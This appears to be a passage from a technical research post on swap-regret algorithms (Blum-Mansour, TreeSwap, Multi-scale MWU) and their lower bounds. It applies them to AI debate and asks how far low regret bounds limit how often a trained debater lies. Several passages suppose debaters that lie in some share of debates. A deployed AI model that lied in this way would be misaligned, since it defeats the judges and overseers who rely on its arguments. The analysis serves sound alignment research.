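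The main idea of the proof is easiest to see in terms of variance. Let xₜ(i) be the probability that each copy plays action i in round t. Since the copies use the same distribution, the probability that both play i is xₜ(i)². Low swap regret brings the joint pattern of play towards a correlated equilibrium. Almost every symmetric zero-sum game has only one, in which both players draw independently from the same distribution y. It follows that

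average of xₜ(i) → y(i), and average of xₜ(i)² → y(i)²

The variance of xₜ(i) over the rounds is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so the variance goes to zero. The copies must therefore play action i with probability close to y(i) in almost every round.

Paes Leme and colleagues compare two algorithms over 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. With an older no-swap-regret algorithm by Blum and Mansour, every pair of moves occurs with an average probability of 0.111, as it would in equilibrium. With exponential weights, each matching pair has a probability of 0.120. This difference implies that the probability of playing rock typically differs from one third by about 9 percentage points. The corresponding swap regret is only about 0.02, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the players' probabilities can still move a lot when swap regret is fairly low.

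The theorem does not extend to zero-sum games in general. In Matching Pennies, both players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A learner with two actions has at most twice as much swap regret as external regret, so ordinary no-regret algorithms already have vanishing swap regret here. Yet exponential weights, one such algorithm, moves away from the equilibrium towards choosing one side with near certainty. Symmetric starting points also matter. Play did not converge when Paes Leme and colleagues ran Blum and Mansour's algorithm on rock-paper-scissors with the players starting from different points.

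Debate may not meet these conditions. If one debater speaks first, or must defend a claim that the other attacks, the game is asymmetric. Assigning the roles by coin toss makes it symmetric, but the new game can have many equilibria, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Matching Pennies has many equilibria after this change. There may also be no unique equilibrium if two wordings of an argument always earn the same reward, because a debater can mix them in any proportion. Switching between equivalent wordings is probably harmless, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the rest of the policy converges.

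### The average and the deployed policy

All these regret bounds concern an average over training, but developers usually deploy one policy, often the last. In Matching Pennies, average play may be close to 50% heads while the last policy plays heads almost every time. A new opponent who knew this would win nearly every round.

One remedy is to store the policies from training and draw one at random for each debate, which reproduces each debater's average play. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves a guarantee for no-regret self-play, but requires storing past policies in this way. Averaging the neural networks' weights would not generally have the same effect, because a network's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights.

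Choosing one stored policy at random and keeping it takes fewer resources but is riskier. If the debater lies in 5% of its debates over training, the chosen policy lies in 5% of its debates on average, given the same mix of questions and opponents. But it could lie much more often, since up to a tenth of the policies could lie in half of their debates. Where the self-play theorem applies, a random policy from a long run is very likely to be close to equilibrium. The last policy may still be far from it, because Paes Leme and colleagues show that a learner can occasionally play arbitrarily and still have no swap regret. Some specialised algorithms stabilise play in zero-sum games, but both players have to use them.

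Games that are not zero-sum have a further problem, because a correlated equilibrium depends on how the players' actions are correlated. In the honest equilibrium of the four-argument game, the debater always argues on the right topic and earns 1. If it chose between its two honest arguments at random, against a new opponent who also chose at random, it would earn only 0.55. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) studies how well learned strategies perform against new opponents in games with more than two players. Its experiments on a small poker game suggest that self-play works well there because play ends up in a region where the game nearly splits into constant-sum games between pairs of players.

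The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on the claim that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. They also propose continuing to train the system during deployment and using it only where a few mistakes can do little damage. Regret bounds are more useful under those conditions because the rounds they average over include the work the system does in deployment.

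## How can swap regret be bounded without counting the actions?

A learner can keep its swap regret low by combining several external-regret learners that revise their play at different speeds. The number of rounds this takes depends on the number of actions, N, only through log N. Older methods look for a replacement for each action separately, so they need more than N rounds.

### One learner for each action

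The best-known older method comes from Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*. It runs N external-regret learners at once, and the learner for action i tries to find the best replacement for i. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner for each action i outputs a distribution qᵢ, where qᵢ(j) is the probability of playing j in place of i.
2. The method arranges these distributions as the rows of an N × N matrix and computes a distribution x that satisfies x(j) = Σᵢ x(i)·qᵢ(j) for every action j.
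3. It plays x and observes the reward r(j) of every action.
4. It gives the learner for action i a scaled-down copy of the rewards, in which action j earns x(i)·r(j).

The distribution x is a stationary distribution of the matrix, so making all the proposed replacements leaves it unchanged. Suppose there are two actions. The learner for action 1 outputs 60% action 1 and 40% action 2, and the learner for action 2 outputs 20% action 1 and 80% action 2. The stationary distribution then puts probability 1/3 on action 1 and 2/3 on action 2. The replacements move 40% of the 1/3 from action 1 to action 2 and 20% of the 2/3 back, and these amounts are equal.

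Because x is stationary, drawing an action from x gives the same result as drawing i from x and then drawing the action from qᵢ. The method's own reward is therefore the sum of the rewards its N learners receive:

Σⱼ x(j)·r(j) = Σᵢ x(i)·Σⱼ qᵢ(j)·r(j)

The rest of the proof is short. Let ρᵢ be the external regret of the learner for action i on its scaled-down rewards, averaged over all T rounds. For every action j,

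(1/T) Σₜ xₜ(i)·[ rₜ(j) − Σₖ qᵢ,ₜ(k)·rₜ(k) ] ≤ ρᵢ

For any swap function π, we can set j = π(i) and add these inequalities over all i. The first terms sum to what the method would have earned under π, and the second to what it did earn, so swap regret is at most the sum of the ρᵢ.

### Why this takes more than N rounds

The N learners have to share the data. The learner for action i receives rewards in proportion to xₜ(i), so over the run it gets the equivalent of Tᵢ = Σₜ xₜ(i) full rounds, and the Tᵢ add up to T. With a suitable choice of learner, its total regret is of order √(Tᵢ·log N). The sum of these regrets is largest when every Tᵢ equals T/N, which gives a total of order √(T·N·log N). Division by T gives

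Swap regret ≤ about √( N·log N / T )

With N actions, an external-regret learner needs roughly log N / ε² rounds of data. This method uses N such learners, each needing that much data, so swap regret falls to ε after about N log N / ε² rounds. For 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 690,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, describes a more general construction by Gordon, Greenwald and Marks that reduces Φ-regret to external regret for any suitable set Φ of replacement rules. Their method runs a single external-regret learner whose options are the rules in Φ, and in each round plays a distribution that the learner's current rule leaves unchanged. The Φ-regret then equals that learner's external regret. But there are N^N swap functions, and the logarithm of N^N is N log N, so exponential weights over all of them would again need about N log N /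 ε² rounds.

Blum and Mansour's method also requires a lot of computation. It keeps N weights for each of N learners, so a million actions require a trillion weights, and it has to find a new stationary distribution in every round. Peng and Rubinstein put the total time at about N³ for a fixed ε, because the method runs for roughly N rounds and each round takes about N² steps. Ito's method, from *A Tight Lower Bound and Efficient Reduction for Swap Regret* (2020), saves some of this work by updating only one randomly chosen learner per round, but it still computes a stationary distribution each time.

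Blum and Mansour asked whether fewer than N rounds could be enough, and proved that they are not if regret counts only the actions the learner samples. In the simplest version of their proof, the opponent gives no reward to any action the learner has already played. Half of the other actions give a reward of 1 or 0 at random, and the rest always give 0.5. The learner gets nothing for repeating an action, but if it keeps trying new ones, it has high swap regret for the same reason as in the earlier coin-flip example. Ito later showed that N log N / ε² is the best possible number of rounds in this setting, up to a constant factor. The question remained open for the distributional setting until 2023.

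### How TreeSwap works

Swap regret can exceed external regret only when the learner changes its play. If a learner plays the same distribution in every round, the best replacement for each of its actions is the best fixed action of the whole run, so its swap regret equals its external regret. But a learner that never changes its play will usually have high external regret. Dagan and colleagues resolve this conflict with TreeSwap, an algorithm that mixes learners that change their play rarely with others that change it often.

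TreeSwap has two settings, M and d, and a full run lasts T = M^d rounds. It arranges external-regret learners in a tree in which each node has M branches. There is one learner at the root, which is level 0, then M learners at level 1, M² at level 2, and so on down to level d − 1. Each learner at level i is active for one block of M^(d−i) consecutive rounds, during which TreeSwap does the following:

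1. It divides the block into M equal parts.
2. It takes a distribution from the learner and keeps it fixed for the whole first part.
3. At the end of that part, it averages each action's reward over the part and gives the averages to the learner as if they were the rewards of a single round.
4. It takes an updated distribution from the learner, keeps it fixed for the next part, and continues in this way until the block ends.

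A new learner with no memory then takes over at that level. Each level has exactly one active learner in every round, and these learners form a path from the root to the bottom of the tree. TreeSwap plays the uniform mixture of their d current distributions. The root learner uses only M distributions in the whole run, while the learners at the bottom level change theirs every round.

### Nine rounds with M = 3 and d = 2

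In the smallest interesting case, a root learner is active for all nine rounds and three lower learners are active for three rounds each. Suppose that in each round, one of two actions, A and B, gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Each learner uses exponential weights, and a reward of g multiplies an action's weight by 8^g, a factor chosen to keep the numbers simple. The last three columns give the probability of action A.

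| Round | Action that pays | Root learner | Active lower learner | TreeSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A | 1/2 | 8/9 | 0.69 |
| 3 | B | 1/2 | 64/65 | 0.74 |
| 4 | B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| 5 | B | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0.39 |
| 6 | B | 2/3 | 1/65 | 0.34 |
| 7 | B | 1/5 | 1/2 | 0.35 |
| 8 | B | 1/5 | 1/9 | 0.16 |
| 9 | A | 1/5 | 1/65 | 0.11 |

The root learner starts with equal weights and keeps them for three rounds. Over those rounds A's average reward is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, so A's weight grows by a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 and B's by a factor of 8^(1/3) = 2. The root learner therefore plays A with probability 2/3 in rounds 4 to 6. Only B earns a reward in those rounds, which multiplies B's weight by 8 and leaves A's unchanged. The weights are now 4 and 16, so A's probability falls to 1/5 for the last three rounds.

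The lower learner that starts in round 1 updates after every round. A gives a reward in round 1, so its weight rises to 8 while B's stays at 1, and A's probability becomes 8/9. After A gives a reward again in round 2, its probability is 64/65. This learner's block ends after round 3, and another lower learner starts in round 4 with A's probability back at 1/2.

TreeSwap earns 0.527 per round on average. The best swap function replaces A with B and keeps B, so it plays B in every round and earns an average of 6/9, or 0.667. The swap regret is therefore 0.140.

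### The proof

If each learner has external regret of at most ε after M updates, then TreeSwap has swap regret of at most ε + 1/d after M^d rounds. The proof compares two kinds of averages.

For each level i from 0 to d, we divide the run into blocks of M^(d−i) rounds and find the fixed action with the highest average reward in each block. Sᵢ is the average of these highest rewards over all blocks. S₀ is thus the average reward of the best fixed action over the whole run, and S_d is the average reward from choosing the best action in every round.

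For each level i from 0 to d − 1, let Rᵢ be the average reward, over the run, of the distributions that the learners at level i output. TreeSwap mixes the levels uniformly, so its average reward is (R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{d−1})/d.

The proof now has three steps.

**Each level does nearly as well as the best fixed action in its blocks.** A learner at level i outputs M distributions, and TreeSwap keeps each of them fixed for one part of the learner's block. The average reward of such a distribution over the part is the same as its reward against the averaged rewards that the learner receives. The learner's external-regret guarantee therefore applies to its whole block, and averaging over all blocks at level i gives

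Sᵢ − Rᵢ ≤ ε

**A swap function cannot raise level i's average reward above Sᵢ₊₁.** Each distribution at level i stays fixed for M^(d−i−1) rounds, which is one block of level i + 1. Applying any swap function π to it gives another fixed distribution, which cannot earn more over those rounds than the best fixed action. So the swapped distributions at level i average at most Sᵢ₊₁, and swapping gains at most Sᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ.

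**The sum telescopes.** The gain from applying π to the mixture is the average of the gains at the d levels, so

Swap regret ≤ (1/d) Σᵢ (Sᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ), where i runs from 0 to d − 1

Now write each term as (Sᵢ − Rᵢ) + (Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ). The differences Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ add up to S_d − S₀, because everything in between cancels. This leaves

Swap regret ≤ (1/d) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ) + (S_d − S₀)/d ≤ ε + 1/d

The last step uses the fact that S_d − S₀ is at most 1, since all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

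In the nine-round example, S₀ is 0.667, S₁ is 0.778 and S₂ is 1, while R₀ is 0.478 and R₁ is 0.576. The sum in the third step gives a bound of (0.300 + 0.424)/2 = 0.362, well above the actual swap regret of 0.140. The bound is loose partly because the proof allows a different replacement in every block, while a real swap function has to replace A with the same action throughout the run.

The differences Sᵢ₊₁ − Sᵢ also explain why TreeSwap needs several levels. Each one measures how much more a player could earn by choosing the best action separately in each of the smaller blocks. If the difference is small at some level, the learners at that level would have low swap regret on their own. The d differences add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/d. Which level that is depends on how quickly the opponent changes the rewards, so nobody can know it in advance. Mixing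 all levels equally gives the average of the differences, which is at most 1/d.

The guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees TreeSwap's distribution before setting the rewards. It also doesn't require exactly M^d rounds. For any number of rounds T between M^(d−1) and M^d, Dagan and colleagues prove a bound of ε + 3/d. The extra 2/d covers the learners, at most one per level, whose blocks are unfinished when the run stops.

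### Where the number of actions remains

The second and third steps of the proof don't use the number of actions. Blum and Mansour's method needs enough data to find a good replacement for each action separately. TreeSwap's proof replaces all the actions in a block with the best one for that block, which gives a valid bound for any number of actions, including infinitely many.

N comes back in the first step, because M has to be large enough for each learner to reach low external regret. To get a total swap regret of ε, we can allow ε/2 for the learners and ε/2 for the term 1/d. The second part requires d = 2/ε. For the first part, exponential weights has external regret of at most √(ln N / (2M)) after M updates, which is at most ε/2 when M is at least 2 ln N / ε². The number of rounds is therefore

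T = M^d = (2 ln N / ε²)^(2/ε)

apart from rounding M and d up to whole numbers. Dagan and colleagues write this as (log N / ε²)^O(1/ε), where O(1/ε) stands for some constant times 1/ε.

For a fixed ε, this is a fixed power of log N, so it eventually grows far more slowly than N. The table compares the two methods at ε = 0.5, where d is 4. The counts for Blum and Mansour's method leave out constant factors.

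| Number of actions | Blum and Mansour | TreeSwap |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 28,000 | 9.8 million |
| One million | 55 million | 152 million |
| One trillion | 110 trillion | 2.4 billion |

The older method needs fewer rounds than TreeSwap for a thousand or a million actions, but far more for a trillion. Squaring the number of actions doubles ln N, which multiplies TreeSwap's number of rounds by about 2⁴, or 16. In general, Dagan and colleagues' bound is better than the older one when ε is well above log log N / log N. However, a swap regret of 0.5 is very high, and the number of rounds grows very quickly as ε shrinks. Both 2023 papers prove that no algorithm can entirely avoid this growth when N is large.

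TreeSwap also reduces the computation per round. It doesn't need a matrix or a stationary distribution, and it keeps only the d active learners in memory. The learners at the bottom level make T updates in total, those one level up make T/M, and so on, for a total of fewer than 2T. To find the average rewards for a block, TreeSwap can keep a running total of each action's rewards and subtract what the total was at the start of the block. With exponential weights, the average time per round is therefore proportional to N, and the memory to N/ε.

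That is still far too much if the actions are texts. But TreeSwap can turn any external-regret learner into a swap-regret learner with about the same average running time per round, so each round is efficient if the problem has an efficient external-regret learner. TreeSwap does need many more rounds than that learner.

### Peng and Rubinstein's version

Peng and Rubinstein independently published nearly the same algorithm at about the same time. They call it Multi-scale MWU, where MWU stands for multiplicative weights update, another name for exponential weights. It runs K copies of exponential weights, called threads, and plays the uniform mixture of their distributions. Thread k restarts every H^k rounds, where H is the block size, and treats each stretch of H^(k−1) rounds as a single round. Thread 1 therefore updates every round, and thread K updates only H times in a full run of H^K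 rounds. This is TreeSwap's schedule, with H in place of M and the levels numbered from the bottom up.

Their proof uses induction, doubling the number of threads at each step. Let δ be the external regret of exponential weights after H updates. With S_d and S₀ as before, the claim for K threads is

Swap regret ≤ (S_d − S₀)/K + δ

With a single thread, the bound follows from the external-regret guarantee. Now suppose it holds for K threads over H^K rounds, and consider 2K threads over H^(2K) rounds. We divide the run into H^K intervals of H^K rounds each, and let V be the average reward from playing the best fixed action in each interval. The K faster threads restart in every interval, so by assumption their swap regret is at most (S_d − V)/K + δ. The K slower threads keep their distributions fixed within each interval, so each interval acts as one long round for them, and their swap regret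 is at most (V − S₀)/K + δ. The full algorithm mixes the two groups equally, so its swap regret is at most the average of these two bounds, which is (S_d − S₀)/(2K) + δ because V cancels.

The telescoping proof gives this same bound just before its last step. The bound shows that swap regret can be much lower than the worst case if one action is close to the best in most rounds, because S_d − S₀ is then small.

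Peng and Rubinstein use 2/ε threads and a block size of 16 log N / ε², for a total of (16 log N / ε²)^(2/ε) rounds. The calculation for TreeSwap above has 2 instead of 16 only because it uses a sharper bound for exponential weights. The exponent applies to this constant too, so at ε = 0.5 the factor of 8 between the two bases becomes a factor of 8⁴, or about 4,000, in the number of rounds.

The papers differ mainly in how general they are. Peng and Rubinstein analyse exponential weights over a finite number of actions. According to them, Dagan and colleagues observed that any external-regret learner could replace exponential weights, which extends the result to some games with infinitely many actions.

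Both papers also use the algorithm to find correlated equilibria. For fixed ε, if every player in a game runs it, their joint play becomes an ε-correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that is a power of log N. Peng and Rubinstein give a simple procedure for two players, Alice and Bob, who each know only their own rewards. In each round, Alice takes a distribution from the algorithm, samples a modest number of actions from it and sends them to Bob, who replies with his best response to the sample. Alice then updates on his reply. The algorithm keeps Alice's swap regret low, and Bob has almost none because his reply is nearly optimal in every round. For fixed ε, the number of bits they exchange is only a power of log N, whereas the best earlier method needed a number roughly proportional to N.

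### Games with infinitely many actions

In some games a player has infinitely many actions. Dagan and colleagues give the example of players who each choose the parameters of a neural network. Bounds that contain log N are useless in such games, but an external-regret learner may still exist if the rewards have enough structure. For rewards that are always 0 or 1, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension.

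The Littlestone dimension is defined for a class of functions that each answer every possible question with 0 or 1. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) defines a mistake tree as a binary tree with a question at each internal node and one branch below it for each answer. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some function in the class gives all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters complete trees of every depth.

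The name "mistake tree" comes from a guessing game. An opponent asks a learner the question at the root, declares the learner's answer wrong, and moves down the branch for the other answer to the next question. If the tree has depth L, the opponent can force L mistakes while some function in the class still fits everything the opponent has declared. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) recounts Littlestone's result that a learner can keep its total mistakes below a fixed limit if and only if the class's Littlestone dimension is finite. Some infinite classes meet this condition, and *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) lists linear separators with a margin as an example. These rules divide points into two groups with a straight boundary and leave a gap on either side of it.

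In a game, the learner's actions take the place of the functions, the opponent's moves take the place of the questions, and the answer is the reward an action earns against a move. The game therefore has dimension at least L for the learner if the opponent's moves can be arranged in a tree of depth L so that, for every path down the tree, some action earns the pattern of rewards along that path.

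A game can have infinitely many actions and still have finite dimension. Suppose the learner and the opponent each name a whole number, and the learner earns 1 if the numbers match. If the opponent names 7, only the action 7 earns 1. The dimension is 1 because no further move can split that single action into two groups.

Suppose instead that the player who names the larger number earns 1, the other earns nothing, and both earn nothing in a tie. The dimension is infinite because the opponent's moves can follow a binary search over arbitrarily many numbers. This game does not even have an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium for any ε below 0.5. In any joint pattern of play, at least one player earns no more than 0.5 on average, but that player could bring its average arbitrarily close to 1 by committing to a large enough number. The gain from committing can therefore exceed any ε below 0.5.

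If the dimension is a finite number L, external regret can fall to ε in about L/ε² rounds, however many actions there are. Dagan and colleagues put such a learner inside TreeSwap, with M of about L/ε² and d of about 1/ε, and obtain swap regret of at most ε after (L/ε²)^O(1/ε) rounds. TreeSwap gives its learners averaged rewards, which are usually not 0 or 1, but they show that averaging does not make the external-regret problem harder. They extend the result to rewards between 0 and 1 with a related measure, the sequential fat-shattering dimension.

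It follows that every game with 0-or-1 rewards and finite Littlestone dimension for all players has an ε-correlated equilibrium for every ε above zero. If all the players run TreeSwap for long enough, the joint pattern of their play is such an equilibrium. These games include every finite game with 0-or-1 rewards. *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2021) had studied learning in them, but before 2023 nobody knew whether all of them had approximate correlated equilibria. The usual existence proofs require either finitely many actions or a compact set of actions with continuous rewards.

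A player's distribution may give positive probability to infinitely many actions, but Dagan and colleagues note that a uniform distribution over a large enough random sample can replace it. The result limits only the number of rounds and does not show that the learner is easy to compute.

The Littlestone dimension can also give a better bound when the number of actions is finite. A tree of depth L has 2^L paths, each needing a different action, so L is at most log₂ N. L can be far smaller, since actions that always earn the same reward count as one. If a judge's verdicts depended only on which of 1,000 types an argument belonged to, the dimension would be at most 9, however long the arguments were. This would reduce the base of TreeSwap's round count but leave 1/ε in the exponent. Dagan and colleagues' lower bound applies even when the dimension is 1.

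## How much accuracy does this cost, and can the cost be avoided?

For texts of ordinary length, TreeSwap needs impossibly many rounds before its guarantee limits how often a debater lies. Against a hostile opponent, any algorithm that handles so many actions needs exponentially more rounds as the permitted regret shrinks. But the known lower bounds don't rule out an algorithm that quickly reaches a moderate regret such as 0.1, and some structure in the rewards makes the problem much easier.

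### The cost for a 200-token text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If an argument is 200 tokens long and each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are N = 50,000²⁰⁰ possible arguments, or about 10⁹⁴⁰. The natural logarithm of this number is only about 2,164.

With d levels, TreeSwap's swap regret is at most 1/d plus the external regret of its learners. Exponential weights reduces that external regret to δ in M = ln N / (2δ²) updates, and the run then lasts M^d rounds. For a swap regret of 0.5, three levels make the first term 1/3, so the learners' external regret can be at most δ = 1/6. M is then about 39,000, and the run takes about 6 × 10¹³ rounds. (An equal split between the two terms would require four levels and about 9 × 10¹⁶ rounds.) For each target, the table uses the number of levels that gives the shortest run. Its last column gives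 the number of rounds exponential weights alone needs to reach the same external regret.

| Swap regret | Levels d | Learners' external regret δ | Updates M | TreeSwap's rounds | Rounds for external regret alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.167 | 39,000 | 6 × 10¹³ | 4,300 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.033 | 970,000 | 10³⁶ | 27,000 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 0.025 | 1.7 million | 10⁵⁰ | 48,000 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.009 | 13 million | 2 × 10⁷⁸ | 108,000 |

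At a million rounds per second, reaching a swap regret of 0.5 would take about two years, and reaching 0.2 would take about two trillion times the age of the universe. Shorter texts help only a little. Halving the length halves ln N, which divides the number of rounds by 2^d, or by 256 at a swap regret of 0.15. At a swap regret of 0.01, TreeSwap would need about 10¹⁰⁰³ rounds, even more than the roughly 10⁹⁴⁷ that Blum and Mansour's method would need.

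Even after 10⁵⁰ rounds, we would know little about the debater's honesty. Suppose the honesty margin γ is 0.3, so that an honest argument would win 30 more debates in 100 than the lie it replaces. If the swap regret ε is 0.15, the ε/γ bound allows lies in up to half of the debater's play. It allows up to two thirds if ε is 0.2, and it sets no limit if ε is 0.5.

These figures are worst-case guarantees. They hold even against an opponent who sees the debater's distribution and sets the rewards to do the most damage, so a real debater may reach low swap regret far sooner. For instance, the term 1/d assumes that choosing the best text in each round would earn an average of 1 more per round than always using the best fixed text. If that difference were only 0.2, the term would shrink to 0.2/d. Two levels would then be enough for a swap regret of 0.15, and the run would take about 2 × 10¹¹ rounds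 instead of 10⁵⁰.

### An opponent who moves through a tree

Both 2023 papers construct an opponent that keeps any learner's swap regret high, which shows that some exponential dependence on the target accuracy is unavoidable. In the main constructions the opponent is oblivious, meaning it draws all the rewards before the first round and so never reacts to the learner.

In the version by Dagan and colleagues, one action earns a reward of 1 in each round and the others earn nothing. The opponent arranges the actions in a binary tree with one leaf per round and goes through the root-to-leaf paths from left to right, one path per round. In each round it draws the rewarded action at random from the current path, favoring nodes further down. With four rounds, the tree has a root, two middle nodes and four leaves. In every round, the rewarded action is the root with probability 1/6, the middle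 node on the current path with probability 1/3, and the leaf on that path with probability 1/2.

Whatever the learner does seems to cause regret. If it plays the current leaf, it earns nothing half the time, and since that leaf is on the path only once, a swap function can replace it with whichever node earned a reward. If it plays the root in the first two rounds, it earns 1/6 per round, while the left middle node would have earned 1/3. Actions off the path earn nothing.

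However, the learner can avoid this by continuing to play the root. Replacing the root with the left middle node would gain 1/6 in each of the first two rounds but lose 1/6 in each of the last two, when the left node is no longer on the path. The expected gain is zero, and the same is true of the right middle node.

Dagan and colleagues prevent this escape by giving every node two actions. Halfway through the rounds in which a node is on the path, the opponent flips a coin. If it lands heads, the node's second action replaces the first, which never gives a reward again. The opponent flips the root's coin after round 2 and the left middle node's after round 1. With probability 1/4, the root's coin lands heads and the left node's lands tails. Both nodes' first actions then give rewards only in rounds 1 and 2, and the left node's is twice as likely to give one. The learner can't later cancel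 the regret from having played the root's first action, and in the first two rounds it couldn't have known how the root's coin would land.

The full proof uses a tree with T leaves, where T is the number of rounds. For each action, there is a replacement whose expected gain is proportional to how much the learner played that action, up to factors of log T. Adding up these gains shows that the average swap regret is at least 1 divided by some power of log T. Keeping the average swap regret below ε therefore requires a number of rounds exponential in some power of 1/ε.

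This argument requires at least four times as many actions as rounds, which is no restriction when the actions are texts. With fewer actions, the opponent stays on each path for several rounds, and a coin flip in each round decides which of the leaf's two actions can earn a reward. By chance, one of the two does better, which forces an average swap regret of about √(N/T), again ignoring logarithmic factors. So any algorithm needs either a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/ε or, like Blum and Mansour's method, about N/ε² rounds.

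Peng and Rubinstein also use an opponent who moves through a tree from left to right, but their tree has K branches at each node and two actions at each leaf. An action's reward is higher the closer the action is to the current leaf, and is −1 once the opponent has passed it. After finishing a branch, the opponent skips the node's remaining branches with probability 1/(2K).

The learner can play an action before, during or after the opponent's visit to its leaf, and all three lead to regret. Before the visit, an action from a later branch earns slightly less than one from the current branch, and the learner never makes up the difference if the opponent skips the later branch. During the visit, one of the leaf's two actions gives a reward slightly more often, but the opponent moves on before the learner can tell which. After the visit, the action only loses reward. At least one of these cases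 accounts for at least a third of the learner's play, so for very large N the average swap regret is at least of order 1/log T.

### The gap between the bounds

The table compares the lower bounds for very large N, where c is a positive constant that differs from row to row. The last column sets every c to 1 and ε to 0.01, only to show how much the exponent matters.

| Lower bound | Opponent | Rounds needed | Example |
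|---|---|---|---|
| Dagan and colleagues | Oblivious | exp(c·ε^(−1/6)) | 9 |
| Dagan and colleagues | Reacts to the learner | 2^(c·ε^(−1/3)) | 25 |
| Peng and Rubinstein | Oblivious | exp(c/ε) | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound is the strongest of the three and comes close to the upper bound of (log N / ε²)^O(1/ε). When both are written as exponentials, the upper bound has an exponent of order (1/ε)·log(log N / ε²) and the lower bound has one of order 1/ε, so the exponents differ only by a factor of log(log N / ε²). But this factor matters in practice, because it is why TreeSwap raises ln N = 2,164 to a high power. The lower bounds require the number of rounds to grow with N only as log N / ε², which external regret already requires. Nobody seems to have shown whether the higher power of log N is necessary. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*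 (2026) describes the bounds from 2023 as nearly matching, and Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, still cite the 2023 rate for swap regret.

The lower bounds are also weaker at moderate regret than their exponential form suggests. With the constants in Peng and Rubinstein's proof, even the smallest tree forces a swap regret of less than 0.0001 per round. The theorem describes how the number of rounds needed grows as ε approaches zero. It does not rule out an algorithm that brings a debater's swap regret down to 0.1, or even 0.01, in a practical number of rounds, although nobody has found one.

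### When only the sampled texts count

All these rates are for the distributional setting. If regret counts only the texts a debater actually produces, the number of rounds has to grow in proportion to N, as Blum and Mansour proved and Ito later made precise.

Long texts are an extreme case of the earlier coin-flip example. If a debater never produces the same text twice, a swap function can replace each text with the best reply of its own round. Let iₜ be the text in round t. Then

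Sampled swap regret = (1/T) Σₜ [ maxⱼ rₜ(j) − rₜ(iₜ) ]

This compares the debater with the best text in every single round, a standard that no learner can meet against a hostile opponent.

Texts this long very rarely repeat. Even if a model chose between just two equally likely options at each of 200 tokens, it would have 2²⁰⁰ equally likely texts, and a repeat would become likely only after about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) texts.

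Sampled swap regret can therefore be high for a debater that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a debater always argues honestly before an erratic judge and wins 60% of its debates. If some other text would have won each debate it lost, its sampled swap regret is 0.4, even though no rule it could have known in advance would have won more debates. The ε/γ bound would then limit lies only if the honesty margin were above 0.4.

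The feedback can be even scarcer, because a judge normally scores only the text it receives. This is called the bandit setting, after a gambler who learns only what the chosen slot machine pays. Dagan and colleagues give a version of TreeSwap for this setting that needs N·(log N / ε)^O(1/ε) rounds, compared with about N² log N / ε² for the best earlier methods. In each round, the algorithm picks one of its levels at random, samples an action from that level's distribution, and records the reward. It keeps each distribution for at least N rounds to collect enough samples to estimate every action's reward.

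For fixed ε, this is the best possible rate apart from powers of log N, but no one can run 10⁹⁴⁰ rounds. In the bandit setting, even low external regret takes a number of rounds proportional to N, because a learner has to try most of the actions if the reward of one gives no information about the others.

### Structure that does not help

Many problems have a huge number of actions only because each action combines many small choices. Two important cases show that this structure does not always remove the exponential scaling.

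The first is the extensive-form game, in which players move in turn and may not see all of each other's moves. Poker and debates with several turns are examples. A strategy gives a move for every situation, so the number of strategies can be exponential in the size of the game tree. Peng and Rubinstein show that exponential weights can still sample from all the strategies efficiently. For any fixed ε, their algorithm therefore finds an ε-correlated equilibrium over whole strategies in time polynomial in the size of the tree, although many researchers had conjectured that such equilibria were intractable to compute.

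*A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) shows that no algorithm can reach low swap regret in a number of rounds that is polynomial in both 1/ε and m, the number of nodes in the tree. The 2023 algorithms need about m^O(1/ε) rounds, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. The paper proves that in general at least exp(c·min{m^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)}) rounds are necessary, even against an oblivious opponent.

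The other case is a combinatorial problem, in which an action consists of d yes-or-no choices, such as which roads to include in a route. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) applies the same lower bound to these problems. If the number of rounds T is far below exp(d), no algorithm can guarantee that its average swap regret falls like any fixed power of 1/T. External regret falls like 1/√T, so dividing it by ten takes 100 times as many rounds, but no fixed factor is enough for swap regret in these problems.

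When all the players use the same suitable algorithm, average swap regret can fall faster than in the worst case. Peng and Rubinstein cite earlier algorithms for which it falls roughly like N/T instead of √(N/T). Reaching an average swap regret of ε then takes roughly N/ε rounds instead of N/ε², which is still more than N.

### Structure that helps

Swap regret falls quickly when an action is a single number and the loss is a convex function of it, so the loss curve has only one valley. For curves whose slope is also bounded, earlier work achieved an average swap regret of about T^(−1/3) after T rounds. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) improves this to about T^(−1/2), which is nearly optimal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average swap regret of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the new rate and a million at the old one. These rates can apply to a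 debater's stated confidence in a claim, which is a single number, but not to its choice of text.

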